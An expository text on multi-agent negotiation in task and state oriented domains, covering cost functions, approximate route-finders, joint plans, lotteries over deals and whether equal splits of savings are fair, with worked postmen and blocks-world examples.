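Except in the fax domain, c is defined as a minimum, which has to be computed. For postmen, this means solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. Counting a route and its reverse as one, there are about 1.8 million possible orders for 10 addresses and more than a quintillion for 20. Good algorithms avoid checking every order, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case without the computing time growing very fast as places are added.

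*Nonmonontone submodular maximization under routing constraints* (2022) uses a cost function that adds a fixed charge for visiting each item to the cost of the shortest route through them. The charges are easy to add up, but the route makes the total NP-hard to determine. Such charges are modular, so a designer can add them to a postmen domain without losing subadditivity or, on a tree, concavity.

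Costs are much easier to calculate on some road networks. *Characterizations of naturally submodular graphs* studies networks on which the lengths of shortest round trips are submodular. It gives one algorithm that recognises these networks and another that finds the shortest round trip on them, and both run in time proportional to the number of places. A designer with such a network therefore has concave costs and can calculate them exactly.

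*Submodularity and the traveling salesman problem* (1999) shows that, for other networks, one cannot always replace the true cost with a concave function that is never too far above it. On planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat map without roads crossing, no fixed limit on the ratio between the two costs works in every case. The result is more favourable when the places are points on a plane and the distances between them are measured in straight lines.

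Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability*, argue that the computing demands of a negotiation mechanism should be measured relative to those of the agent's own planning problem. A postman has to find a good round even with nobody to negotiate with. This is fair for the agent's own letters, but negotiation also requires the costs of sets the agent would never otherwise consider. To compare every way of dividing six addresses between two postmen, an agent needs the costs of all 63 non-empty sets of those addresses.

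Real delivery companies have had to estimate their costs. Sandholm (1993) built a system called TRACONET, in which the dispatch centres of different companies bought and sold deliveries from one another. Calculating exact costs would have taken exponential time, so each centre used an approximate route-finder. The trucks could drive any route it found, so its estimate was never below the true minimum. Sandholm and Lesser (1997) later used data from five dispatch centres to study how such agents form coalitions, and reported in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* that the problems were too large for any agent to solve exactly with the technology of the time.

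### What an approximate route-finder can break

An overestimate can cause harm because its size can vary from one set of tasks to another. For example, a post office might be at 0 on a straight street, with addresses numbered by their distance from it and negative numbers to the left. A simple route-finder always goes to the nearest unvisited address, then returns to the post office after the last one.

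| Addresses | Route it finds | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 0, 2, 8, 0 | 16 | 16 |
| −3 | 0, −3, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| −3, 2, 8 | 0, 2, −3, 8, 0 | 26 | 22 |
| −3, 2, 5, 8 | 0, 2, 5, 8, −3, 0 | 22 | 22 |

With addresses −3, 2 and 8, the postman goes to 2 first, turns back to −3 because it is slightly closer than 8, and then walks the whole length of the street to 8. The estimated cost is 26, but separate rounds for −3 and for 2 and 8 would cost 6 + 16 = 22, so the estimates are not subadditive. If an address at 5 is added, the postman continues to 8 before turning back, and the estimate falls to 22. The estimates are therefore not monotonic either, since adding an address lowers the estimated cost. A street is a tree, so the true costs are concave, and the route-finder alone causes both failures.

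These errors would affect a negotiation. If one postman has letters for 2 and 8 and another has one for −3, combining their rounds appears to waste 4 units, although the true cost is the same either way. A postman with letters for −3, 2 and 8 would appear to gain 4 by accepting a letter for 5, or by inventing one. Sandholm describes similar effects in TRACONET, where a centre offers a delivery to others at a price based on its estimated saving from not making the delivery itself. If the estimate is too low, other centres may not bid even when a trade would benefit both sides, and if it is too high, the centre receives bids that would lose it money.

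Designers can restore monotonicity and subadditivity without finding the true minimum. For each set of addresses, the agent uses the cost of the lowest-cost round, or collection of rounds, that it has found to cover every address in the set, rather than the direct estimate for that set. The route for −3, 2, 5 and 8 also serves a postman who has nothing for 5, so −3, 2 and 8 can cost no more than 22. Making the two separate rounds gives the same figure. If the agent does this for every set, the resulting costs have both properties, though they are not necessarily concave. With many addresses there are too many sets to check, so an agent can compare only those that come up in the negotiation.

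Both agents also need to use the same route-finder. TRACONET let each centre choose its own, so two centres could calculate different costs for the same deliveries even if their trucks were identical. That would violate the condition that c is the same for every agent. Companies that want to use the TOD model should therefore agree on a method for estimating costs when they agree on the protocol.

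## Specifying states, joint plans and cost vectors

Because agents in an SOD can help or hinder one another, the designer has to describe all their actions together and give each agent's part its own cost.

### The formal definition

Zlotkin and Rosenschein define an SOD as a tuple (S, A, 𝒥, c).

- S is the set of all possible states of the world.
- A is an ordered list of n agents.
- 𝒥 is the set of all possible joint plans. A joint plan J moves the world from one state to another and consists of one role for each agent, so J = (J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ).
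- c is the cost function. It gives each joint plan a cost vector, which is a list of n numbers. The number in position i, written c(J)ᵢ, is the cost of role i.

Suppose the husband in the couple who share a car drives for 35 minutes in total and drops his wife off after 15. If each of them counts only travel time, this joint plan has the cost vector (35, 15). An agent with no role has a cost of 0, so if the wife stays at home and her husband drives straight to work, the vector is (20, 0). The formal definition specifies positive costs, but it must also allow zeros to cover cases like this.

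A joint plan can take any form that lets the designer work out the cost of each role. In many domains it is a sequence of actions for each agent, plus a list of which actions must come before others. The cost function can also depend on the initial state. In deliveries, for example, driving to a warehouse costs more when the truck starts further away.

In an SOD, each agent in a joint plan is committed only to its own goal and its own role. The wife gets into the car because she wants to reach her office, whether or not her husband reaches his. If one agent dropped out, the other would carry on only if that served its own goal. The term "joint plan" implies more commitment in some other AI research, such as Cohen and Levesque's work on teamwork in the early 1990s, where the agents share a goal and commit themselves to achieving it together.

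Two agents with symmetric abilities can swap roles without changing what each role costs, but the swapped plan may no longer achieve both goals. If the couple swapped, the husband would get out at his wife's office and she would drive on to his. The roles would still cost 35 and 15, but each spouse would end up at the other's workplace. Before allowing a lottery over roles, a designer should check that the original and swapped plans both achieve both goals. They usually do when agents are moving blocks, because the final state doesn't depend on who moved what.

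### Goals as sets of final states

An encounter in an SOD consists of an initial state s and one goal for each agent, written (s, (G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ)). Each goal Gᵢ is the set of all final states that agent i would accept. The husband's goal contains every state in which he is at work, wherever the car and his wife are. With two agents, a joint plan achieves both goals if it ends in a state that belongs to both sets.

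A goal may contain infinitely many states, as long as the designer can describe them finitely. For example, "block B is on some other block" is a valid goal however many blocks there are.

The definition excludes two kinds of goal. The first is a goal that an agent can partly achieve, which needs a Worth Oriented Domain. The second is a goal that depends on what another agent turns out to want, such as "whatever agent 2 wants, prevent it", because it does not specify a fixed set of states. But if agent 1 knows that agent 2 wants the white block in slot 1, agent 1 can express its wish to interfere as an ordinary goal, the set of all states in which the white block is somewhere else.

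Because a goal concerns only the final state, it can't directly express a wish about what happens along the way, such as keeping a doorway clear throughout or finishing by noon. A designer can include such wishes by adding the relevant history to the state, such as the time or whether anything has blocked the doorway.

### Stand-alone cost

To find an agent's stand-alone cost, the designer considers only one-agent plans, in which every other agent does nothing. Let c(s → f) be the cost of the cheapest one-agent plan that moves the world from state s to state f. Then

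c(s → Gᵢ) = the minimum of c(s → f) over all states f in Gᵢ.

An agent's stand-alone cost is 0 if the initial state already satisfies its goal, and infinite if no one-agent plan reaches a state that does.

The calculation ignores the other agents' actions but leaves their belongings where they are, so the cost of the husband's carpentry includes moving the car even if his wife parked it in the garage. The formula also lets the agent choose whichever acceptable final state costs least to reach, regardless of how it affects the others. Two agents' lowest-cost plans can therefore be incompatible even when some other final state would satisfy both.

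### Reversing a stack of blocks

The slotted blocks domain has a table with a fixed number of slots, each of which can hold a stack of blocks of any height. An agent can pick up the top block in a slot or put the block it is holding into a slot, on top of any blocks already there. Each operation costs 1, and an agent can hold only one block at a time.

Suppose slot 1 contains a white block on top of a black one, and slots 2 and 3 are empty. The goal is to reverse the stack, so that the black block is on top of the white one in slot 1. An agent working alone needs eight operations:

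1. Move the white block to slot 2 (cost 2).
2. Move the black block to slot 3 (cost 2).
3. Move the white block back to slot 1 (cost 2).
4. Move the black block onto it (cost 2).

Two agents need only four operations between them. One picks up the white block and the other the black block. The first agent puts the white block back in slot 1, and the second puts the black block on top. Each agent performs two operations, so the cost vector is (2, 2).

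The black block has to leave slot 1 before the white one can return. A lone agent has one hand, so it must put both blocks down somewhere else in the meantime. Two agents can hold them instead. More agents would not lower the total below 4, because someone has to pick up and put down each block at least once.

The saving depends on treating "pick up" and "put down" as separate operations. Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast this with the ordinary blocks domain, where the only operation is to move a block from one place to another at a cost of 2. If agents in the slotted domain had only that operation, they would have to move each block somewhere else before returning it to slot 1. Reversing the stack would take four moves and cost 8 in total, however many agents took part. If two agents split the work equally, each would have a cost of 4 instead of 2.

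| Operations available | One agent | Two agents | Total for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and put down, 1 each | 8 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Move only, 2 each | 8 | (4, 4) | 8 |

A lone agent gains nothing from splitting an operation into finer ones, so a designer who tests the model with one agent would not notice the difference between the two versions. An operation is worth splitting whenever another agent could do something useful between its two halves.

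The slots matter too. On a table without marked positions, a lone agent can put the white block anywhere and place the black block on top of it, which costs only 4. Two agents could share that work but not reduce the total.

The published descriptions of these domains need two small repairs. In the ordinary blocks domain, the "move" operation only places a block on top of another block. Taken literally, no block can ever return to the table, although one of the sample goals is to have every block there. In the slotted domain, the listed facts cover only which block is on which, which block is in which slot, and which blocks have nothing on top. The designer needs to add which block an agent is holding, and decide whether an agent may finish while still holding one. If it may, emptying a slot that contains one block costs 1 instead of 2.

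Agents can benefit from such a plan even when their goals differ. Suppose the white block is in slot 1, the black block is in slot 2 and slot 3 is empty. One agent wants the white block alone in slot 2, and the other wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either agent acting alone would have a cost of 4, because it would first have to move the other block out of the way. Together, they each pick up one block and put it down in the desired slot, again with a cost vector of (2, 2).

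### Goals that need more than one agent

Some states are impossible for a lone agent to reach. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the number of agents needed to reach a goal its parallelism factor. If no number of agents could reach the goal, the factor is infinite.

Removing a slot from the stack example changes the parallelism factor from one to two. With only slots 1 and 2, a lone agent cannot reverse the stack and leave it in slot 1. It can move the white block to slot 2 and put the black block on top, which reverses the stack but leaves it in the wrong slot. Moving the blocks back one at a time restores the original order. The stand-alone cost is therefore infinite, while two agents can still reach the goal at a cost of 2 each.

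It may also happen that each agent can achieve its own goal alone, but no single agent can achieve both goals. In the same two-slot world, suppose agent 1 wants the black block on top of the white one, in either slot, which has a stand-alone cost of 4. Agent 2 wants both blocks in slot 1, which is already true, so its stand-alone cost is 0. The only state that satisfies both goals is the reversed stack in slot 1, and reaching it takes two agents. A designer who looked only at one-agent plans would wrongly conclude that the goals were incompatible.

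### Sharing a communication line

In the shared resource domain, agents take turns using a resource with limited capacity, such as a bridge or a communication line. In each unit of time, an agent either uses the resource, waits for it at a cost of 1, or does neither. The state records what each agent is doing and how many units of use it has had. An agent achieves its goal when it has had all the use it needs and has stopped using the resource.

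In the earlier example, three agents need a line for 2, 3 and 2 units of time, and two agents can use it at once. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give two schedules, each a joint plan.

| Time unit | Schedule 1: agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Schedule 2: agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | use | use | wait | use | wait | use |
| 2 | use | use | wait | use | wait | use |
| 3 | – | use | use | – | use | – |
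| 4 | – | – | use | – | use | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | use | – |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The cost vectors are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0), compared with a stand-alone cost of zero for every agent.

Schedule 1 finishes after four units of time and Schedule 2 after five, but the cost vectors don't reflect this difference because the agents care only about their own waiting. If the owners also want the line to be free early, the designer has to include that in the costs.

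Other schedules have the same total cost. The rules allow an agent to stop using the line and resume later, so agents can share the waiting. For example, agent 3 could use the line in units 1 and 2, agent 1 in units 2 and 3, and agent 2 in units 1, 3 and 4. Agents 1 and 2 would then wait one unit each, giving a cost vector of (1, 1, 0). This schedule also finishes after four units. Agents 2 and 3 could instead share the waiting, for a vector of (0, 1, 1), or agent 1 could do it all, for (2, 0, 0).

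Agents 1 and 3 can't share the waiting at this total cost. If each of them waited once during the first two units, neither would have finished by the third, and all three agents would still need the line, so someone would have to wait again.

### What the model takes as given

The two-schedule example shows how much the outcome depends on the list of joint plans. If the agents could choose only between Schedules 1 and 2, one of them would have to do all the waiting, although a more even division costs no more in total. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the agents can find the joint plans and calculate the cost of each role.

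This is a large assumption. Ten different blocks in four slots can form more than a billion arrangements, even without counting those in which an agent is holding a block. The agents also need more than the plan with the lowest total cost, because another plan may divide the work in a way that both prefer. They must also solve a separate planning problem to find each agent's stand-alone cost. If an agent fails to find its lowest-cost plan for working alone, it will overestimate that cost and may accept a deal that makes it worse off.

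### Finding plans for self-interested agents

Later researchers worked on the planning problem itself. *Game-theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning* (2015) cites earlier work on "planning games", on cost-optimal planning by self-interested agents, and on methods in which agents repeatedly revise their plans in response to each other. Much of the recent work is about movement on a map, where costs are easy to define and collisions are a natural example of interference.

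In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied agents, such as drones, that need paths through shared airspace without colliding. Each agent has a value for reaching its destination and a cost per time step. Its cost in a joint plan is the cost per step multiplied by the number of steps its path takes, including waiting. Finding the best set of paths for the whole group is NP-hard, and the leading exact method can take exponentially longer as agents are added.

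Their faster methods plan for one agent at a time, giving each the best path that avoids the paths of higher-priority agents. One method tries a fixed number of random priority orders and keeps the result with the greatest total benefit. This lets the researchers handle problems with hundreds of agents, but the method may not find the best joint plan.

The methods also require that an agent's cost for a given path does not depend on the paths the others take, although the others can still force it to take a longer path. Friedrich and colleagues explain that their algorithms would not be well defined without this condition, because each agent would have no best path of its own to start from. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's cost vectors are more general because they assign costs to a whole joint plan, so one agent's actions can raise or lower the cost of another's role.

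Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, use the same kind of costs but search for plans differently. Their algorithm starts from the number of steps each agent would need alone. If two robots need 6 and 8 steps, it first looks for collision-free paths of lengths (6, 8) that leave the robots with similar net benefits. If there are none, it tries (7, 8) and (6, 9), adding one step to one robot's path at a time. Multiplying each number of steps by that robot's cost per step gives the cost vector, so the algorithm in effect searches through cost vectors, starting from the stand-alone costs.

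In tests on small maps, this method took less than 0.04 seconds. Anand and colleagues also tested a method that starts with each agent's shortest path and resolves collisions one by one. It took between 0.6 and 34.6 seconds on an empty 16-by-16 grid.

Collisions are purely harmful side effects, but Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, model two travellers who can help each other at certain places. Suppose one person needs 10 minutes to open a gate but two people need only 4, and the travellers arrive at minutes 3 and 5. If the first waits for the second, both leave at minute 9 instead of at minutes 13 and 15. Counting only the time spent at the gate, the cost vector is (6, 4) instead of (10, 10). The first traveller's cost depends on when the second arrives, which Friedrich and colleagues had to rule out.

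Shedlezki and Agmon measure each agent's gain as Zlotkin and Rosenschein first did, by the time it saves compared with taking its shortest route alone. But they do not assume binding commitments, so they accept a joint plan only if neither agent could arrive sooner by switching to a different route while the other kept to its own. They prove that at least one such plan always exists, although it may involve no cooperation. In any such plan that involves cooperation, the agents meet once, travel together and then separate for good.

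With this structure, the algorithm has to keep at most one plan for each place where the agents might stop cooperating, because any other stable plan ending there is no better for either agent. It can therefore list every stable plan worth considering in polynomial time. If several remain, the agents can hold a lottery between different joint plans, which the basic SOD model does not allow.

Agents that cannot make binding commitments can end up taking longer routes. In one of Shedlezki and Agmon's examples, the shortest shared route passes a point where one agent would do better to leave early. That would make the other agent worse off, so the stable plan takes both on a longer route that avoids that point. If the agents could bind themselves to stay together, they would take the shorter route. In simulations, the gap between stable plans and the plan with the lowest total travel time widened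 as cooperation at each stop saved more time.

Adding agents quickly increases both the number of plans and the difficulty of comparing them. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes this as a fundamental obstacle to using game theory for large groups that must act in real time. It presents reducing the number of agents in the calculation as the most practical remedy, unless the problem has some special structure, such as agents with identical aims.

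*Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) reduces what agents need to know about one another. It starts with several feasible outcomes that the agents rank differently. The agents repeatedly choose among them in an auction and are guaranteed to agree within a limited number of steps, without revealing how much they value each outcome. An agent therefore doesn't have to know the others' entries in the cost vector, but the method still needs a list of outcomes to start from.

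Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, drop the joint plan. Their agent starts with no information about the others and plans only for itself, revising its plan as it observes what they do. They compared 13 planning methods on route-finding problems with up to 50 agents, and a simple cautious approach performed well in most cases. Such an agent can avoid getting in another's way, but it cannot arrange for another agent to hold the black block while it puts down the white one.

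## Calculating what each agent gains from a deal

A designer can work out what each agent would gain from the possible deals in an encounter, and compare them, in six steps.

1. Find each agent's stand-alone cost.
2. List the candidate deals.
3. Calculate each agent's expected cost under each deal.
4. Subtract that from the agent's stand-alone cost to get its utility.
5. Discard every deal that gives an agent a negative utility. Also discard every deal that another deal dominates, meaning that the other deal is better for at least one agent and no worse for either.
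6. Compare the remaining deals, which form the negotiation set, by the product of the two utilities.

The two tests in step 5 can come in either order, because a deal that dominates an individually rational deal gives each agent at least as much and so is individually rational too.

### Deals and their costs

In a TOD, a pure deal divides the work so that agent 1 does the tasks in D₁ and agent 2 does those in D₂. Together, the two sets must contain every task that either agent started with. In a mixed deal, the agents keep to this division with probability p and swap sets with probability 1 − p. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which D₁ contains all the tasks and D₂ is empty, so agent 1 does everything with probability p and nothing otherwise.

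In a State Oriented Domain (SOD), a pure deal is a joint plan that achieves both agents' goals. A mixed deal, called a mixed joint plan, uses a lottery to decide which agent takes which role.

In the formulas below, i is the agent whose utility we want and k is the other agent.

| | TOD | SOD |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost | c(Tᵢ) | c(s → Gᵢ) |
| Pure deal | (D₁, D₂), where D₁ ∪ D₂ = T₁ ∪ T₂ | J, ending in a state in both G₁ and G₂ |
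| Mixed deal | (D₁, D₂):p | J:p |
| Expected cost | p·c(Dᵢ) + (1 − p)·c(Dₖ) | p·c(J)ᵢ + (1 − p)·c(J)ₖ |
| Utility | c(Tᵢ) − expected cost | c(s → Gᵢ) − expected cost |

A pure deal is a mixed deal with p = 1. Since p can be any number from 0 to 1, nobody can list all the mixed deals. The designer instead lists the divisions or joint plans and leaves p as a variable.

In the earlier school run, for example, parent A has to go to Hill and North and parent B to Hill and South, so each has a stand-alone cost of 20 minutes. If A drives to Hill and North while B drives only to South, their costs are 20 and 10, and their utilities are 0 and 10. If they toss a fair coin to decide who does which part, each has an expected cost of ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 and a utility of 5. Tossing a fair coin to decide who does the whole job gives the same figures, because ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 is also 15.

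Every TOD encounter includes the conflict deal, (T₁, T₂), a pure deal in which each agent does its own tasks. Each agent's cost is then its stand-alone cost, so both utilities are 0. The agents carry out this deal by default if they fail to agree, so neither accepts a deal with a negative utility. An SOD has no such default, because the agents' separate plans may not achieve both goals. A utility of 0 in an SOD may therefore be better or worse than the outcome of failing to agree.

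The two sets in a pure deal may overlap. In their 1989 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein required them to be disjoint, which made sense because each task was a letter that only one postman could carry. In the 1996 version a task is an address, and both agents may need to visit it. In the school run's conflict deal, both parents go to Hill, so a rule against overlaps would exclude that deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein mention that the parents' protocol might forbid two trips to the same school. Such a rule would not lose any savings, since dropping a duplicate task never raises an agent's cost, but the designers would have to make an exception for the conflict deal.

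### Why the agents need lotteries

Zlotkin and Rosenschein introduce lotteries using the earlier choice between a plan whose roles cost 6 and 3 and a plan whose roles cost 5 each. Without a lottery, the agents have to choose between saving a unit of work and sharing the work equally. Tossing a fair coin to assign the roles in the first plan saves the unit and gives each agent an expected cost of 4.5, whatever their stand-alone costs are. In general, if the agents can swap roles and still achieve both goals, a coin toss over a plan gives each of them a lower expected cost than any plan with two equal roles and a higher total cost.

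In a TOD, the agents may need a lottery to save anything. On the eight-place network from the discussion of concavity, suppose agent 1 has letters for four neighbouring addresses on the ring and agent 2 has letters for the other two. Working alone, agent 1 would walk 6 and agent 2 would walk 4. One agent could deliver everything in a round of 7, saving 3 in total.

No fixed division lets them share that saving. Agent 2 refuses any round longer than 4. Within that limit it could visit its own two addresses or some other set, but any other set leaves agent 1 with a round of 7, which is longer than agent 1 would walk alone. If agent 1 delivers everything, the utilities are −1 and 4, and if agent 2 does, they are 6 and −3. The conflict deal is therefore the only individually rational pure deal, and it saves nothing. If a lottery decides which agent does the whole round, both can expect to walk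 less than they would alone.

### The total saving is constant

For a given division, the lottery affects only how the agents share the cost. Their expected costs add up to c(D₁) + c(D₂) whatever p is, so they can lower the total only by choosing a different division.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that in a subadditive TOD with two agents, every mixed deal in the negotiation set has the same total cost, the cost of one agent doing everything. Let a and b be the stand-alone costs of agents 1 and 2, and let c without an argument be the combined cost, c(T₁ ∪ T₂).

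Subadditivity means that c(D₁) + c(D₂) can never be less than c. Suppose that it is greater for some mixed deal (D₁, D₂):p. The agents could then switch to an all-or-nothing deal in which agent 1 does everything with probability

q = [p·c(D₁) + (1 − p)·c(D₂)] / c.

Agent 1's expected cost is q × c, the same as before. The total expected cost has fallen to c, so agent 2's expected cost must be lower. The all-or-nothing deal therefore dominates the original deal, so the original cannot be in the negotiation set. q is a valid probability because neither set of tasks can cost more than all the tasks together.

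Under the postmen's conflict deal, for example, agent 1's cost is 6 and agent 2's is 4. If agent 1 instead does the whole round with probability 6/7, and agent 2 does it otherwise, agent 1's expected cost is still 6, but agent 2's falls to 1.

Every deal that survives step 5 thus has a total cost of c, and the two utilities always add up to the same number:

u₁ + u₂ = a + b − c.

For the postmen, this is 6 + 4 − 7 = 3. The agents only have to negotiate how to divide it.

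The proof depends on subadditivity, and the result can fail without it. In the earlier delivery example, each warehouse has a cost of 1 alone, but the two together have a cost of 3. Suppose agent 1 has to deliver to both and agent 2 only to the one on the right, so that a = 3, b = 1 and c = 3. If agent 1 takes the left warehouse and agent 2 the right, each has a cost of 1 and their utilities are 2 and 0, a total saving of 2. An all-or-nothing deal saves only 1 in total, but it can give each agent a utility of 0.5. Both deals are in the negotiation set, because moving from either to the other makes an agent worse off. A product-maximising mechanism picks the all-or-nothing deal, since 0.5 × 0.5 is more than 2 × 0. One driver then travels 3 units, although two drivers could have made the same deliveries in a total of 2.

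### Deriving the equal split

Let S be the total saving, a + b − c. If agent 1's utility is u, agent 2's is S − u, and the product of their utilities is u(S − u). Its derivative with respect to u is S − 2u, which is zero when u = S/2. The second derivative is −2, so this is a maximum. A mechanism that maximises this product over mixed deals therefore gives each agent half the saving.

Some deal must actually produce that split, and an all-or-nothing deal always can. Agent 1's expected cost has to be

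a − (a + b − c)/2 = (c + a − b)/2.

In an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 pays c with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected cost is pc. Setting the two equal gives

p = (c + a − b) / (2c).

This is never below 0 or above 1, because neither a nor b can exceed c.

For the postmen, p = (7 + 6 − 4)/14 = 9/14. Agent 1 delivers all the letters with probability 9/14 and agent 2 with probability 5/14, so their expected costs are 7 × 9/14 = 4.5 and 7 × 5/14 = 2.5. Subtracting these from 6 and 4 gives each agent a utility of 1.5. The agents reach this deal when both declare their letters truthfully.

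The table shows how other odds would divide the same saving.

| Probability that agent 1 does everything | Expected costs | Utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 3, 4 | 3, 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3/5 | 4.2, 2.8 | 1.8, 1.2 | 2.16 |
| 9/14 | 4.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 6/7 | 6, 1 | 0, 3 | 0 |

Agent 2 would do better alone at values below 3/7, and agent 1 would do better alone at values above 6/7. The negotiation set contains every value between those limits, and its midpoint is 9/14.

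Because all these deals have the same total, the ties described earlier for fixed deals disappear. Several mixed deals may have the largest product, but each agent gets the same utility from all of them, so it doesn't matter to either agent which one the mechanism picks.

The saving in a TOD also has an upper limit. Doing both agents' tasks costs at least as much as doing the costlier set alone, so S can never exceed the smaller stand-alone cost. Under an equal split, each agent saves at most half of that, so two agents with the same tasks and stand-alone costs of 8 save 4 each. An SOD has no such limit. The two agents who reversed a stack of blocks by each holding one had stand-alone costs of 8 and roles that cost 2, so each saved 6.

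### When an SOD lottery cannot equalise the savings

The SOD paper describes the lottery as a way to equalise the agents' benefit from a joint plan. The lottery can do this only when the plan's roles differ enough in cost.

Suppose the roles cost r₁ and r₂. The agents' expected costs then differ by (2p − 1)(r₁ − r₂). For equal savings, that difference has to match the difference between their stand-alone costs, a − b. Solving for p gives

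p = 1/2 + (a − b) / [2(r₁ − r₂)].

The all-or-nothing formula is the case where the roles cost c and 0. If the roles cost 6 and 3 and the stand-alone costs are 8 and 6, then p = 5/6. Agent 1's expected cost is 5.5 and agent 2's is 3.5, so each expects to save 2.5.

The formula gives a valid probability only if the agents' stand-alone costs differ by no more than the costs of the two roles do. In a TOD, the all-or-nothing deal always meets this condition, because its roles differ in cost by c and neither stand-alone cost exceeds c. An SOD may have no joint plan in which one agent does everything, so the condition can fail.

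Suppose the stand-alone costs are 11 and 4, and one plan has roles that cost 6 and 3. Equal savings under this plan would require costs of 8 and 1, but no lottery can raise an agent's cost above 6 or lower it below 3. The best the agents can do is always give agent 1 the larger role, for utilities of 5 and 1 and a product of 5. Suppose another plan has roles that cost 8 and 2, for utilities of 3 and 2 and a product of 6. The product-maximising mechanism picks this second plan, although its total cost is 10 instead of 9. Deals in an SOD's negotiation set can therefore have different total costs, and the agents may accept a less efficient plan to get a more even split.

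### If the protocol forbids lotteries

Some designers may not want their agents to gamble. Zhang's *Axiomatic Characterization of Task Oriented Negotiation* examines this case using an encounter with three tasks. Agent 1 has to do tasks X and Y, which cost 2 together, and agent 2 has to do Y and Z, which cost 4. Doing all three costs 5, so the agents can save 1 in total. With lotteries, agent 1 does everything with probability (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3, and each agent saves 0.5 on average.

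Without lotteries, whichever agent drops the shared task gets the whole saving. X alone costs 1 and Z alone costs 3.

| Agent 1 does | Agent 2 does | Costs | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y, Z | 1, 4 | 1, 0 |
| X, Y | Z | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Y | X, Z | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

All three deals have a product of 0, so the product doesn't distinguish between them. The first two both dominate the third, so the third is not Pareto optimal, although Zhang lists all three as such.

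Zhang instead chooses the deal in the negotiation set that keeps the difference between the agents' costs closest to its original value. Agent 2 started with 2 more units of work than agent 1. The difference is 3 under the first deal and 1 under the second, so they tie, each being 1 away from the original. The third deal would keep the difference at exactly 2, but it is excluded only because it isn't Pareto optimal. The change in the cost difference equals the gap between the agents' savings, so the method picks the most even split of the saving that a fixed division allows. Zhang proves that at most two different pairs of utilities can tie in this way, but the agents would still need a way to choose between them.

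### Whether equal savings are fair

Under the postmen's deal, agent 1 expects to walk 4.5 and agent 2 expects to walk 2.5. Agent 1 still walks more because it started with more to walk. An equal split of the saving always preserves the difference between the agents' distances, which here is 2 both before the deal (6 − 4) and after it (4.5 − 2.5).

The main argument for an equal split is that neither agent can save anything without the other. If either refuses the deal, both lose the whole saving, so neither has a better claim to a larger share. On this view, agent 2 has no duty to help with agent 1's extra letters.

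Sharing the work equally is a different standard. With a fair coin, both postmen would expect to walk 3.5, but agent 1 would save 2.5 and agent 2 only 0.5. Agent 2 would still accept that deal, but in other encounters the agent with the lower stand-alone cost would refuse an equal split. If the stand-alone costs are 10 and 2 and the combined cost is 10, each agent's share is 5, more than twice the second agent's stand-alone cost.

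A stronger alternative is to reduce each agent's cost by the same percentage. The postmen's combined round costs 30% less than their separate rounds, so agent 1's cost would be 4.2 and agent 2's would be 2.8. This deal is also individually rational in every subadditive TOD, because the combined cost never exceeds the sum of the separate costs. Equal savings would instead reduce agent 1's cost by 25% and agent 2's by 37.5%, so the agent with less work would save a larger percentage. A company that shares delivery costs with a much smaller one might object to that difference.

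Zhang's work shows that it matters a great deal whether gains are measured as differences or percentages. Zhang proves that, in subadditive TODs with lotteries, three standard solutions from bargaining theory always select the same deals. The Nash solution maximises the product of utilities. The egalitarian solution gives both agents the same utility and makes it as large as possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain from any individually rational deal. The three solutions coincide because either agent could gain at most the whole saving (3 for the postmen), so equal fractions are also equal amounts.

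Zhang also shows that five conditions are enough to single out these deals. Four are fairly weak: the solution must be individually rational and Pareto optimal, it must always exist, and it must treat deals with the same costs alike. The fifth requires the agents' workloads to stay as close as possible to the original distribution, which Zhang measures by the difference between their costs. Using the ratio instead would change the original 6 to 4 split to 4.2 to 2.8, which is the equal-percentage deal. We therefore can't use the proof to decide whether equal savings are fairer than equal percentages, because it assumes the measure that favours equal savings.

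The agreement between the three solutions also depends on both agents measuring costs in the same units. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views of utilities. In the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, they are numbers with no concrete meaning, while in the egalitarian solution they are real quantities, such as willingness to pay. Suppose the postmen's designers decide that each unit agent 2 saves should count double. The Nash solution stays at 9/14, since doubling one agent's utilities doubles every product. The egalitarian solution moves to 4/7, where agent 1 saves 2 units and agent 2 saves 1, which counts as 2. Designers who defend the equal split as fair are therefore assuming that utilities are comparable, even if their mechanism only maximises the product.

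### Before and after the lottery

The agents' savings are equal only on average, before anyone draws lots. The postmen's lottery has two possible results.

| Result | Probability | Agent 1's saving | Agent 2's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 delivers everything | 9/14 | −1 | 4 |
| Agent 2 delivers everything | 5/14 | 6 | −3 |

Each agent saves 1.5 on average, but neither ever saves exactly that amount. The loser also walks further than it would have without a deal. In an all-or-nothing deal the loser can never gain, because it does all of both agents' tasks.

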